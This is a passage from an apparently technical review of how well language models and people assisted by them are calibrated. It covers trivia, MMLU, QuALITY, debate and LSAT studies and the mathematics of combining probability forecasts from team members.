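Chhikara took the idea of giving models answer options from research on people, who become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. But the models seem mainly to have become more accurate. If GPT-4o-mini was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on SimpleQA fell by only about 5 points, from about 84% without options to 79% with them, while its accuracy rose by 39 points.

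Answer options raise a model's accuracy partly by allowing lucky guesses and partly by letting it recognise an answer it couldn't have produced. GPT-4o-mini wrote the incorrect answer options, some of which may have been easy to rule out. A low calibration error on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's confidence will match its accuracy in ordinary conversation, where nobody supplies a list containing the right answer.

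### People and models on the same questions

*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 human teams and three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Mistral-7b-Instruct) in live trivia matches. Each of the 243 questions is a series of at least five sentences of clues that become easier, not a multiple-choice question. A team can interrupt at any point to answer, but it risks being wrong if it answers too early and losing the question to its opponent if it waits too long.

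The best human teams gave more right answers than any model, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than people did. In a separate survey, 15 players wrote down a guess after every clue and said whether they would have interrupted. When their guess was right, they would have interrupted more than half the time on most questions, compared with less than 45% for the models. They were also usually less likely than the models to interrupt when their guess was wrong. Most of the players were less accurate than the best models for much of each question, so knowing more doesn't explain their better timing.

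The models' expected calibration errors (ECEs) were high. Based on the models' stated confidence, ECE was 22 points for GPT-4o, 26 for GPT-4 and 78 for Mistral. Using token probabilities instead raised GPT-4o's ECE to 35 points. ECE could not be calculated for the people because they only decided whether to interrupt and never gave their confidence as a percentage.

Sung and colleagues conclude that people are generally better calibrated than models. They have good evidence that experienced trivia players chose better moments to answer, but two features of the design favoured the players. First, the researchers set the confidence level at which each model interrupted, using records of human play on older questions that were easier for models. A different level would have changed the models' timing but not their calibration. Second, the question writers saw GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked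 and rewrote clues until the model failed on all but the last two sentences. Gigerenzer and colleagues showed that selecting hard questions can produce overconfidence in people, and choosing clues that mislead a model should do the same to models.

GRACE also introduces a calibration score that penalises a model more for a confident mistake when few people have found the answer yet. The score is useful for finding dangerous errors, but it doesn't measure calibration as defined here. A model gets a perfect score only if it is right and fully confident from the first clue, so a model with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy would still be marked down.

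*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a different result for 200 multiple-choice questions answered with stated confidence. Two models got better Brier scores than the human tester. Only one tester is named as the baseline, so the comparison is weak evidence about people in general. The two models may also have scored better because they knew more, not because they were better calibrated.

### The newest models

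In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had the best Brier score, 0.103, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, found that OpenAI's 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident. In the part of the test with "buried" evidence, the model gave at least 90% confidence to 118 of 123 answers. Its average confidence in those 118 answers was 98%, but only 81% were right. Across all 123 answers, its ECE was about 19 points. Nearly all the answers had almost the same confidence, so a user couldn't have used the confidence scores to pick out the wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 used more of the confidence scale and was better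 calibrated.

The same family of models did somewhat better at ranking mathematical problems by difficulty. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra selected 100 unsolved conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, then tried to settle the 87 that remained after an audit. Its confidence ranked the problems better than chance (AUROC 0.71), but it could still have been far too optimistic about all of them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found widespread overconfidence when models filled gaps in formal proofs.

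The calibration errors above 70 points on Humanity's Last Exam date from early 2025 and are a poor guide to later models. The first models tested got very few questions right, so their confidence could exceed their accuracy by a wide margin. A model that gets 60% right can't be overconfident by more than 40 points on average, even if it gives 100% confidence for every answer. Its calibration error would probably be much lower than those early figures even if it were just as confident as the first models.

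### Are more accurate models better calibrated?

More accurate models are usually better calibrated on hard tests. When Chhikara tested nine models on SimpleQA with answer options, GPT-4o was the most accurate and had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). The three least accurate models each answered less than 46% of the questions correctly and had the highest ECEs, at 36 or 37 points. On TriviaQA with answer options, where every model answered at least 79% correctly, the more accurate models were not consistently better calibrated. GPT-4o was again the most accurate but ranked sixth for calibration. Llama-3-70B had the lowest ECE, 2.6 points, though its accuracy was 4 points below GPT-4o's.

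In the MMLU results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, higher accuracy did not always come with better calibration. In each of the three model families, the larger post-trained model was more accurate and better calibrated than the smaller one. But post-training raised accuracy and worsened calibration in all six models.

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer a counterexample from open-ended questions about local cultures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of 21 models, at 68%, but its ECE was 39 points. GPT-5.2 was right on 45% and had an ECE of 34 points. Gemini's figures are hard to reconcile, because a model that is right 68% of the time and always gives 100% confidence has an ECE of 32 points. Gemini could reach 39 on the same answers only if it were also badly underconfident on some of them. Chen and colleagues may have measured calibration on a harder selection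 of questions, and the comparison is weak evidence until that is clear.

In the study of 11 models, o3 is the clearest case of confidence that barely changed when accuracy did. Its average confidence was between 82% and 83% on the science questions, the true/false trivia and the logic puzzles, so it looked well calibrated only where its accuracy happened to be close to that range. It was the most accurate model on the trivia, at 86%, and had the lowest ECE, 4 points. It was also the most accurate on the science questions, at 98%, but there it had the highest ECE, 15 points.

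## What happens to calibration when people answer with a model's help?

A language model's help can make people both more accurate and more confident. How their calibration changes depends on which rises more and on whether they were overconfident or underconfident before. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, confidence rose by 8 or 9 points more than accuracy on both MMLU and QuALITY. That made people slightly overconfident on MMLU but removed most of their underconfidence on QuALITY.

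### Ten people and a chatbot

The experiment was about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Bowman and colleagues tested whether non-experts could get reliable answers from an unreliable chatbot just by talking to it. The chatbot was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and answered 57% of MMLU questions correctly, about as many as Gemma 3 (4B), a far smaller model from 2025.

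Five people worked on MMLU and five on QuALITY. Each answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the chatbot anything and restart the conversation if they suspected a mistake. For QuALITY, the chatbot received the whole story, and participants could search the text or ask about it within the five-minute limit. They marked their confidence on the five-point scale described earlier and then saw the right answer.

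Seeing the correct answers may have taught people how far to trust the chatbot, so their calibration could be worse in real use, where nobody tells them the correct answer. With practice, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Any practice effect would also have helped people more on the unassisted questions, which came last.

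The results cover only four people per task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task who did much better without help than the other four (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), because the experiment required people who knew less than the chatbot. Including these two would have raised the unassisted averages to about 63% and 57%, so the chatbot's benefit would probably have looked smaller.

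| | MMLU: accuracy | MMLU: calibration error | QuALITY: accuracy | QuALITY: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 6 points | 48.6% | 17 points |
| People alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 10 points | 50.0% | 15 points |
| Chatbot alone | 57.2% | 6 points | 59.2% | 7 points |
| Chatbot alone, reasoning first | 65.6% | 16 points | 66.9% | 17 points |
| People with chatbot | 75.4% | 12 points | 76.8% | 7 points |
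| People with chatbot, weighted vote | 78.0% | 18 points | 86.0% | 11 points |

The calibration errors weight five bins equally, so they are not ECEs. The weighted vote combined the four participants' answers to each question, giving more weight to confident answers. In "reasoning first", the chatbot wrote 20 explanations, a scoring model picked the best one, and the chatbot chose an answer based on it.

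On both tasks, people with the chatbot were about 10 points more accurate than the chatbot's best result. Compared with people alone, their calibration error was twice as high on MMLU (12 points against 6) but less than half as high on QuALITY (7 against 17). The chatbot's calibration got much worse when it reasoned before answering, probably because written reasoning inflates option probabilities.

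### Confidence rose by more than accuracy

The average confidence figures suggest that the chatbot's help had much the same effect on both tasks:

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, people alone | 54% | 57.2% | −3 points |
| MMLU, people with chatbot | 80% | 75.4% | +5 points |
| QuALITY, people alone | 38% | 48.6% | −11 points |
| QuALITY, people with chatbot | 75% | 76.8% | −2 points |

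With a model's help, people's accuracy on MMLU rose by 18 points and their confidence by 26. On QuALITY, accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by 37. The effect on calibration differed mostly because of how confident people had been without the model. Under the QuALITY time limit, they had been underconfident, so the extra confidence brought them closer to their actual accuracy. On MMLU, their confidence had already nearly matched their accuracy, so the increase made them overconfident.

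People could also check the chatbot more easily on QuALITY. They asked it for a quotation that contained the answer, or searched the story for names and terms it had mentioned. On MMLU, they had nothing to check its facts against, so they could only question it in different ways, such as by presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question and clearing the conversation in between. Bowman and colleagues sometimes saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible. Being able to check may have helped calibration on QuALITY, but the experiment can't separate this effect from that of the different starting points.

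### What 100 questions can show

Each condition had about 400 answers, from four people answering the same 100 questions. If a question is misleading, all four may get it wrong, so the answers carry less information than 400 independent ones would. Even if they carried only as much as 100 independent answers, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 6.6 points. The actual differences were 18 and 28 points, so the sample is large enough to show that the chatbot made these people more accurate.

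The calibration errors are less certain, because even perfectly calibrated people would score about 5 points by chance with 400 independent answers and a plausible spread over the five levels. By the noise formula given earlier, an even spread would give about 3 points, but people with an average confidence of 80% must have used the lower levels much less, which adds noise. The score from chance would be higher still because the answers are not independent.

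The rise from 6 to 12 points on MMLU could therefore be mostly chance, but the fall from 17 to 7 on QuALITY is harder to explain that way. The shift in the signed gap has a standard error between 3 and 7 points, depending on how independent the answers are, so a shift of 8 or 9 points in one task would not be convincing. It is more believable because it appeared in both tasks, with different people.

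### The most confident votes

The clearest sign of miscalibration is in the weighted votes. Bowman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that the four participants gave to each option and chose the option with the highest product. Multiplying raises confidence sharply when people agree. If two people both give option B 80%, their combined confidence in B is 98% after the products are rescaled to total 100%. That would be justified if people made their mistakes independently, but these four had all consulted the same chatbot.

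The assisted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, and 81% of those answers were right, which means about 16 errors. On QuALITY, it reached 99% on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them, which means about 11 errors. A calibrated vote would have made about one error on each set at that confidence, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

The five-bin error of 18 points on MMLU is a poor summary of this problem. The 99% votes go into the top bin, which has a gap of about 19 points but contributes only about 4 of the 18 points. If all five bins were in use, the other 14 points came from four bins with at most 16 votes in total. With four votes in each of those bins, perfectly calibrated votes would show gaps almost as large by chance. If the 99% votes had their own bin, they would contribute 15 points to an ordinary ECE on MMLU and 10 on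 QuALITY.

### Judging the model or deferring to it

In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people answering MMLU questions sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. These results don't support the participants' own view that they succeeded through careful questioning. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

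Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest. Such a team can outperform both the person and the chatbot without anyone noticing a mistake by the chatbot, as long as the person knows the answers to some questions the chatbot gets wrong. The advantage would shrink as models get more of those questions right.

The evidence for this is indirect. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong whatever strategy they used. The reanalysis also found no such pattern on QuALITY, where people could rarely know the answer in advance and had to work with the story.

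If people did defer, their confidence on those questions amounted to an estimate of how often the chatbot was right. The next two experiments by Recchia and colleagues tested people on questions where they had little choice but to rely on the model. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two options, and the models' answers were right on 75% of them.

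A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes the smaller experiment in detail. Each of 192 people answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. They were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than guessing, and 71% of the time after the conversation. The 71% was significantly lower than they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

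Their typical confidence in GPT-3.5's answer rose from 53% to 81%. That is 6 points above the 75% accuracy, but the gap doesn't show that they were overconfident, because the 81% is not an ordinary average. The researchers averaged log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and converted the result back to a probability, which gives extra weight to confidence near 100%. For someone who reports 60% once and 99% once, the ordinary average is 79.5%, but this method gives 92%. The ordinary average of their confidence in GPT-3.5's answer could well have been close to 75%.

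People had some ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The odds they gave to GPT-3.5's answer grew about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. Part of this difference arose because GPT-3.5 sometimes switched to the right answer during the conversation and gave arguments for it.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they rated their confidence in each option, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and rated their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final rating. The instructions described the model as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

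The research did not make participants more accurate than GPT-4. Final accuracy was 74% for people without the list and 73% for people with it, compared with 75% for GPT-4. Ten other people who did the same research without seeing any AI answers were also right 73% of the time. That group was small and not randomly assigned, but its result suggests that GPT-4's answers did not help much.

After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Confidence rose less for wrong answers, with the odds growing from the first rating to the last by a factor about half as large as for right ones. Confidence in wrong answers rose even in the second group of recruits, whom Recchia and colleagues paid a $15 bonus for each question they got right.

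People can become more confident in some wrong answers and still be well calibrated. Suppose someone is 75% confident in each of GPT-4's 48 answers, which matches its accuracy because 36 are right. They then do some research, which seems to support 32 of the 36 right answers and 8 of the 12 wrong ones. Of the 40 supported answers, 32 are right, so confidence in them should rise to 80%. Of the other 8 answers, 4 are right, so confidence in them should fall to 50%. Average confidence in the 12 wrong answers would then fall from 75% to 70%, even though it rose for 8 of them.

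If average confidence in the wrong answers rises instead, either people had trusted GPT-4 too little before the research, or they read too much into research that turned up nothing against it. Recchia and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call confirmation bias, and the participants' notes support this. On a question that GPT-4 had got wrong, one person found nothing that specifically disputed its answer, concluded that it must be correct, and remarked that they could have marked it 100%. When a non-expert has 20 minutes to research a law or surgery question, failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence that the answer is right.

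The experiment doesn't show how large the resulting calibration error was, because the paper reports final accuracy and confidence in GPT-4's answers, but no ECE.

### Estimating a score after using ChatGPT

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked people to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and then estimate how many they had got right. People in the ChatGPT groups used GPT-4o and had to send it at least one message about each problem. In the second study, the researchers added a group who worked alone, and they promised extra money for accurate estimates.

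| | People | Right answers out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second study, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second study, alone | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, using ChatGPT raised people's true score by 3.6 and their estimated score by 3.5, so the overestimate stayed about the same. This doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that AI leads people to overestimate their performance even as it improves it. Their first study did find more overestimation with ChatGPT, but its comparison group came from other researchers' earlier study, which had a different sample. The groups in the second study were not perfectly matched either, because the researchers excluded 43 people who worked alone and only 5 who used ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly.

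People's estimates of their total score can differ widely from their average confidence in single answers, as they did for the students Gigerenzer and colleagues tested. Participants here also rated each answer on a 100-step slider from "unsure" to "certain". In the second study, weighting the average ratings reported for right and wrong answers by accuracy gives an overall mean of about 85 with ChatGPT and 75 without it. If a rating of 85 meant 85% confidence, people would be overconfident by 18 points with ChatGPT and by 27 points without it. These gaps are rough because the slider had no percentages on it, but they suggest that help reduced overconfidence by raising accuracy more than confidence.

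The opposite happened in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, and people's confidence and accuracy without help again explain much of the difference. People who worked alone on the LSAT problems already gave an average rating of 75 while getting about half of them wrong, so their confidence had less room to rise. With a model's help, average confidence was between 75% and 85% in both experiments, although accuracy ranged from 65% to 77%. OpenAI's o3 showed a similar pattern in the previous section.

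Many participants seem to have based their estimates on their opinion of ChatGPT. In the first study, 59% described relying on it heavily, often by copying in the question and accepting the answer. On average, they thought ChatGPT alone would have solved nearly 18 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.65 in 100 test runs. A few impossible entries may have inflated that estimate, but people clearly overestimated the model. In both studies, those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2.

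The slider ratings were little help in finding the mistakes. In the second study, people using ChatGPT gave an average rating of 86 to right answers and 83 to wrong ones. AUROC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it, only a little better than chance.

### Judging a debate between models

Some researchers have tried to improve human judgement by having two experts argue for opposite answers, so that each can point out the other's errors. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this on two-option QuALITY questions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judges saw only the arguments and short quotations from the story. For comparison, other sessions used a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The experts were either students and researchers or GPT-4.

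| | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 11 points |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 17 points |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 16 points |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% | 17 points |

Debate between people gave the best accuracy and the lowest calibration error, while debate between copies of GPT-4 gave no clear benefit on either measure. Chance accounts for a good part of the measured calibration errors. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 8 points after 80 decisions spread evenly over the five bins from 50% to 100%, and about 6 points after 154. Some of human debate's advantage in calibration may therefore come from its larger number of sessions.

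In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they reported 90% or more, even though the researchers ranked them by a proper scoring rule and told them the right answer after each session. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time, the same accuracy as the 99% votes on QuALITY in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues.

If the ECE includes the confidence judges gave at every stage of a session, the ranking changes and GPT-4 debates have the lowest error. This is because judges spent much of the time between 50% and 60% confidence, where they were well calibrated. Michael and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a success for GPT-4, since a judge who has learned almost nothing can still be well calibrated at 55%.

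Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result a few months later with stronger debaters, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They also used QuALITY stories that the judges couldn't read. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after talking to a consultant, and they were better calibrated after debates. They were also more accurate after debates when the researchers discarded the least confident decisions, whatever the cut-off.

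*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar difference for claims about COVID-19, on which judges already had opinions. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and 9.9% with a debate. These figures are changes in confidence on wrong answers only, so they don't measure the judges' overall calibration.

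The consultants in the two QuALITY studies argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with them would have been right only half the time. But most chatbot users get help from a model that normally argues for the answer it rates most likely, so agreeing with it is often a good strategy.

The smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues is closer to ordinary use, because GPT-3.5's own answer was right on three out of four questions. Before the conversation, half of the participants read one argument from GPT-3.5 for each option. They became more cautious than the others, raising their odds on the model's answer about threefold rather than fivefold, and they were more accurate on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong.

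Their Brier scores were nevertheless worse (0.376 against 0.329), although their accuracy was at least as good (73% against 69%). These Brier scores probably add the errors on both options, which doubles the score, since always answering 50% would score only 0.25 by the definition used earlier. Recchia and colleagues point out that the less cautious group mostly deferred with high confidence to a model that was usually right, which produces good Brier scores. With a less accurate model, the same confidence would have given that group worse scores.

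## Why can a team be miscalibrated when its members are not?

A rule for combining answers can create calibration error even when every member is perfectly calibrated. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who used the chatbot to answer MMLU questions were only slightly overconfident, but the weighted votes that combined their answers were badly overconfident.

A team can be miscalibrated when its members are not because calibration describes one respondent at a time. A person's calibration measures how often they are right when they report, for example, 80% confidence, but not whether the model tends to be wrong on the same questions. The correct confidence for the team depends on both.

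### Averaging makes a team underconfident

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 two-option questions. Each is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, so both are perfectly calibrated. Their errors are independent, so the model is just as likely to be right on the questions the person gets wrong as on the others. The team's confidence in an option is the average of the probabilities that the person and the model give it.

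| | Questions | Team's confidence | Team's accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose the same option | 68 | 80% | 94% | −14 points |
| They choose different options | 32 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The two members are both right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, so an answer they agree on is right 64 times out of 68, or 94.1% of the time. Their average confidence in that answer is still 80%, because averaging doesn't count agreement between two separate sources as extra evidence. When they disagree, one gives an option 80% and the other gives it 20%, so the average is 50% and the team has to guess. The 14.1-point gap applies to the 68% of questions on which they agree, so the team's ECE is 0.68 × 14.1 = 9.6 points.

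The team is right on 80 questions, no more than either member alone. But its Brier score is better, at 0.131 compared with 0.160 for each member, because its confidence separates the answers that are likely to be right from those that are less likely. Averaging was worthwhile here, even though it made calibration worse.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts of a yes/no event is miscalibrated if the forecasts sometimes differ and each has a weight above zero. The theorem doesn't require independent errors.

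A short calculation shows why. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two probabilities that option A is right, and let $y$ be 1 if A is right and 0 if not. The combined forecast is $q = wp_1 + (1-w)p_2$, where $w$ is the weight on the first forecast, and E means the average over all questions. If a forecast $p$ is calibrated, then $\text{E}[py] = \text{E}[p^2]$, because A is right on a share $p$ of the questions with that forecast. Therefore

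$$\text{E}[q(y-q)] = w\,\text{E}[p_1^2] + (1-w)\,\text{E}[p_2^2] - \text{E}[q^2] = w(1-w)\,\text{E}[(p_1-p_2)^2].$$

If $q$ were calibrated, the left side would be zero. The right side is zero only if the two forecasts are always equal, so the average is miscalibrated if they ever differ. The right side is then positive, which means the average is underconfident. Option A is right more often than $q$ where $q$ is high and less often where $q$ is low.

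An extreme case shows that team miscalibration doesn't require independence. If the model has no information about the answers and always reports 50% confidence, averaging that with the person's 80% gives 65%. The team gives the person's answer every time and is right on 80% of the questions, so it is underconfident by 15 percentage points.

The right side of the formula grows with the difference between the forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, likewise warns that choosing more diverse forecasters can improve a single best estimate but harm the combined probabilities. Averaging is still common in economics and weather forecasting. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes that forecasters usually estimate the weights from past results but sometimes give two sources equal weight.

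A related limit on accuracy applies when there are more than two options. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) studies groups of neural networks whose probabilities are averaged. The group chooses the option with the highest average probability, which may not be every member's first choice, so the group's average confidence cannot exceed the members' average confidence in their own choices. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy, so a group that is more accurate than its average member must be underconfident.

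Averaging can improve calibration when the members are overconfident. If the person and the model in the example each reported 94% instead of 80%, each would be overconfident by 14 points, but their average would be almost perfectly calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, give this as one reason averaging has worked well in practice, where forecasts are often too narrow.

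When the members are calibrated, their average needs adjusting. Ranjan and Gneiting pass it through an S-shaped curve, the cumulative beta distribution, and choose its two parameters from past results. With both parameters set to 3, the curve turns 80% into 94% and leaves 50% unchanged, which is almost exactly the correction the example needs.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Gneiting and Ranjan point out that the best combined forecast would use all the information behind the separate forecasts, but usually only the forecasts are available. Two people who each report 80% may have noticed different clues, in which case the combined forecast should be 94%, or the same clue, in which case it should stay at 80%.

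Multiplying and rescaling probabilities, as the weighted vote did, gives the correct result if every option was equally likely at the start and the pieces of evidence are independent once the right answer is fixed. For the person and the model above, it gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%.

Suppose four people each give 60% to option B on a four-option question and 13.3% to each of the others. Multiplying their probabilities gives $0.6^4 = 0.130$ for B and about 0.0003 for each other option. Rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives 99% confidence in B.

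If all four people copied their answer from one model that is right 60% of the time, B is still right only 60% of the time. The rule has counted one piece of evidence four times, and the team is overconfident by 39 points. The people can also share evidence in part, for example if two of them used one model and two used another:

| Independent sources behind the four answers | Correct confidence in B | Confidence from multiplying |
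|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 99% |
| 2 | 87% | 99% |
| 3 | 97% | 99% |
| 4 | 99% | 99% |

Bowman and colleagues' four participants shared one chatbot. One way to see how many mistakes they had in common is to calculate how accurate a simple majority vote would be if four equally good people made independent mistakes on equally hard questions, with ties settled at random:

| | One person | Vote with independent mistakes | Actual weighted vote |
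|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, alone | 57% | 74% | 66% |
| MMLU, with chatbot | 75% | 92% | 78% |
| QuALITY, alone | 49% | 62% | 50% |
| QuALITY, with chatbot | 77% | 93% | 86% |

The actual vote gave more weight to confident answers, so it should have done at least as well as a simple vote if people's confidence was informative. It fell short in all four rows. When people used the chatbot, the shortfall grew from 8 points to 14 on MMLU, as we would expect from double counting, but shrank from 12 points to 7 on QuALITY. With 100 questions per row, each actual figure has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so these changes are only suggestive.

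The chatbot was therefore probably not the only source of shared mistakes. People who work separately can still choose the same misleading option, especially on QuALITY, whose questions were written so that hurried readers would get them wrong. Giving each participant a different model would remove the errors that come from sharing a chatbot, but not those that come from misleading options.

### Deferring on the harder questions

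A person might also use a model only when they don't know the answer. Suppose the person knows that a model is right on 65% of all questions, and defers to it on the half they can't answer themselves. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, so the model is right on 75% of the questions the person can answer but only 55% of the rest.

If the person reports 65% confidence whenever they defer, they are overconfident by 10 points on those answers, because 65% is the model's accuracy across all questions and its accuracy is lower on the ones where they defer. If the person is calibrated on their own answers and reports a different confidence level for them, this overconfidence adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 points to the team's ECE.

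The same 65% would instead be too low if the model were better on the questions that the person couldn't answer. This might happen on QuALITY, where only the chatbot had time to read the whole story.

A separate confidence figure for each question doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, warn that a model's calibrated 95% may be far from calibrated on the questions where a person chooses to defer to it. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to 100 answers and is right on 95 of them. If the person answers 80 of those questions unaided and the model's five mistakes are all among the other 20, the model is right on only 15 of the 20 answers the person uses, or 75%, so its confidence in those answers is 20 points too high.

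### No rule is safe for every team

Peng and colleagues prove a more general limit for yes/no questions. They consider any fixed rule that takes calibrated probabilities from two or more respondents and produces an answer. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate respondent, whatever the questions and whatever the pattern of errors. They show that a reliable rule must always follow the same respondent, except when another respondent is completely certain. (It may also pick either answer when the respondent it follows is at exactly 50%, as long as it always picks the same one.)

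Their proof builds sets of questions on which a given rule fails. Here is a small set of 34 questions made by the same method:

| Questions | Right answer | Person's probability of yes | Model's probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 40% | 80% |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 100% |
| 12 | Yes | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | No | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 12 | Yes | 80% | 100% |

Both respondents are perfectly calibrated. For example, the person gives "yes" a probability of 80% on 15 questions, and the answer is yes on 12 of them. Each respondent alone gets 29 of the 34 questions right.

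A team that follows its more confident member gets only 28 questions right. It is wrong on the six questions where one member gives 80% to yes and the other gives 40%, because the answer to those questions is always no. The team reports 80% confidence on all six, although each member's answers at 80% confidence are right four times out of five overall. Averaging or multiplying the members' probabilities leads to the same six mistakes.

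In this example, the team gets 31 questions right, more than either member alone, if it follows the person except when the model is completely certain. This exception is safe because a calibrated respondent who reports 100% confidence is never wrong, whatever the other respondent thinks. Real people and models don't meet that standard. In the experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, students were wrong on 11% of the answers they gave with 100% confidence.

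The theorem concerns the worst case and doesn't show that teams usually do worse than their members. It also covers only accuracy on yes/no questions, and Peng and colleagues leave open whether it extends to questions with more options. For squared error, simple averaging is always at least as good as the worse of the two respondents. Still, the theorem shows that good calibration alone isn't enough to make teamwork safe. A successful rule also needs something like independent errors or past data on how often each respondent is right when the other disagrees.

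### Calibration within groups of questions

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, ask whether a team keeps the distinctions that its members can make. They define calibration relative to a grouping of the questions. A respondent is calibrated for a grouping if, within each group, the probability they give to each option equals the share of questions for which that option is right. If there is only one group, the respondent only has to report the overall shares every time, much as Ada always said 70%, but if each question is its own group, they have to give the true probability for every question.

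When a model supplies a probability for every option but a person supplies only an answer, a program can combine the two. The best possible program provably stays calibrated for the model's groups, because it receives the model's probabilities in full. Under fairly general conditions, it is not calibrated for the person's groups.

Suppose a doctor recognises two kinds of skin lesion that the model can't tell apart. There are 100 lesions of each kind, and 90% of the first kind and 60% of the second are harmless. Nalisnick and colleagues assume that a person gives each answer with the probability they privately assign to it, so the doctor answers "harmless" for 90 lesions of the first kind and 60 of the second. Of those 150 lesions, 81 + 36 = 117 are harmless, or 78%.

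When the program receives the answer "harmless", the best it can do is report 78%, which is 12 points too low for the first kind of lesion and 18 points too high for the second. The doctor could distinguish the two kinds, but her one-word answer didn't include that information. The problem remains if she always chooses the more likely option, because she would then answer "harmless" for all 200 lesions.

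A simulation in the paper measures the size of this error. The person and the model each see a clue with four levels, and the chance that the answer is yes rises from 12% when both clues are at the lowest level to 96% when both are at the highest. The best program's ECE within the person's groups was 0.090 when the two clues often matched and 0.144 when they were unrelated. The larger error is expected because the model's output then contained no information about what the person had seen.

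These errors of 9 and 14 points can't be compared with the team errors in the previous section. The program's ordinary calibration error is zero because it is designed to report the share of yes answers for each combination of inputs. It resembles the respondent to the history and law questions, who was calibrated overall but not within either subject. Such errors matter to a patient with the second kind of lesion, but they can't explain why a team is overconfident across all its answers.

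Asking the person for a confidence rating would convey more of what they know, but Nalisnick and colleagues left ratings out because people's ratings are often poorly calibrated. They suggest collecting several answers from the person instead, or training the model to be calibrated within the person's groups as well.

### When a better-calibrated model makes a worse team

Nalisnick and colleagues also study a method that Kerrigan and others proposed in 2021. It needs a record of how often the person gives each answer when each option is right. If $f_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$ and $c_{k,h}$ is how often the person answers $h$ when $k$ is right, then

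$$P(k \mid \text{person answers } h) = \frac{c_{k,h}\, f_k}{\sum_j c_{j,h}\, f_j}.$$

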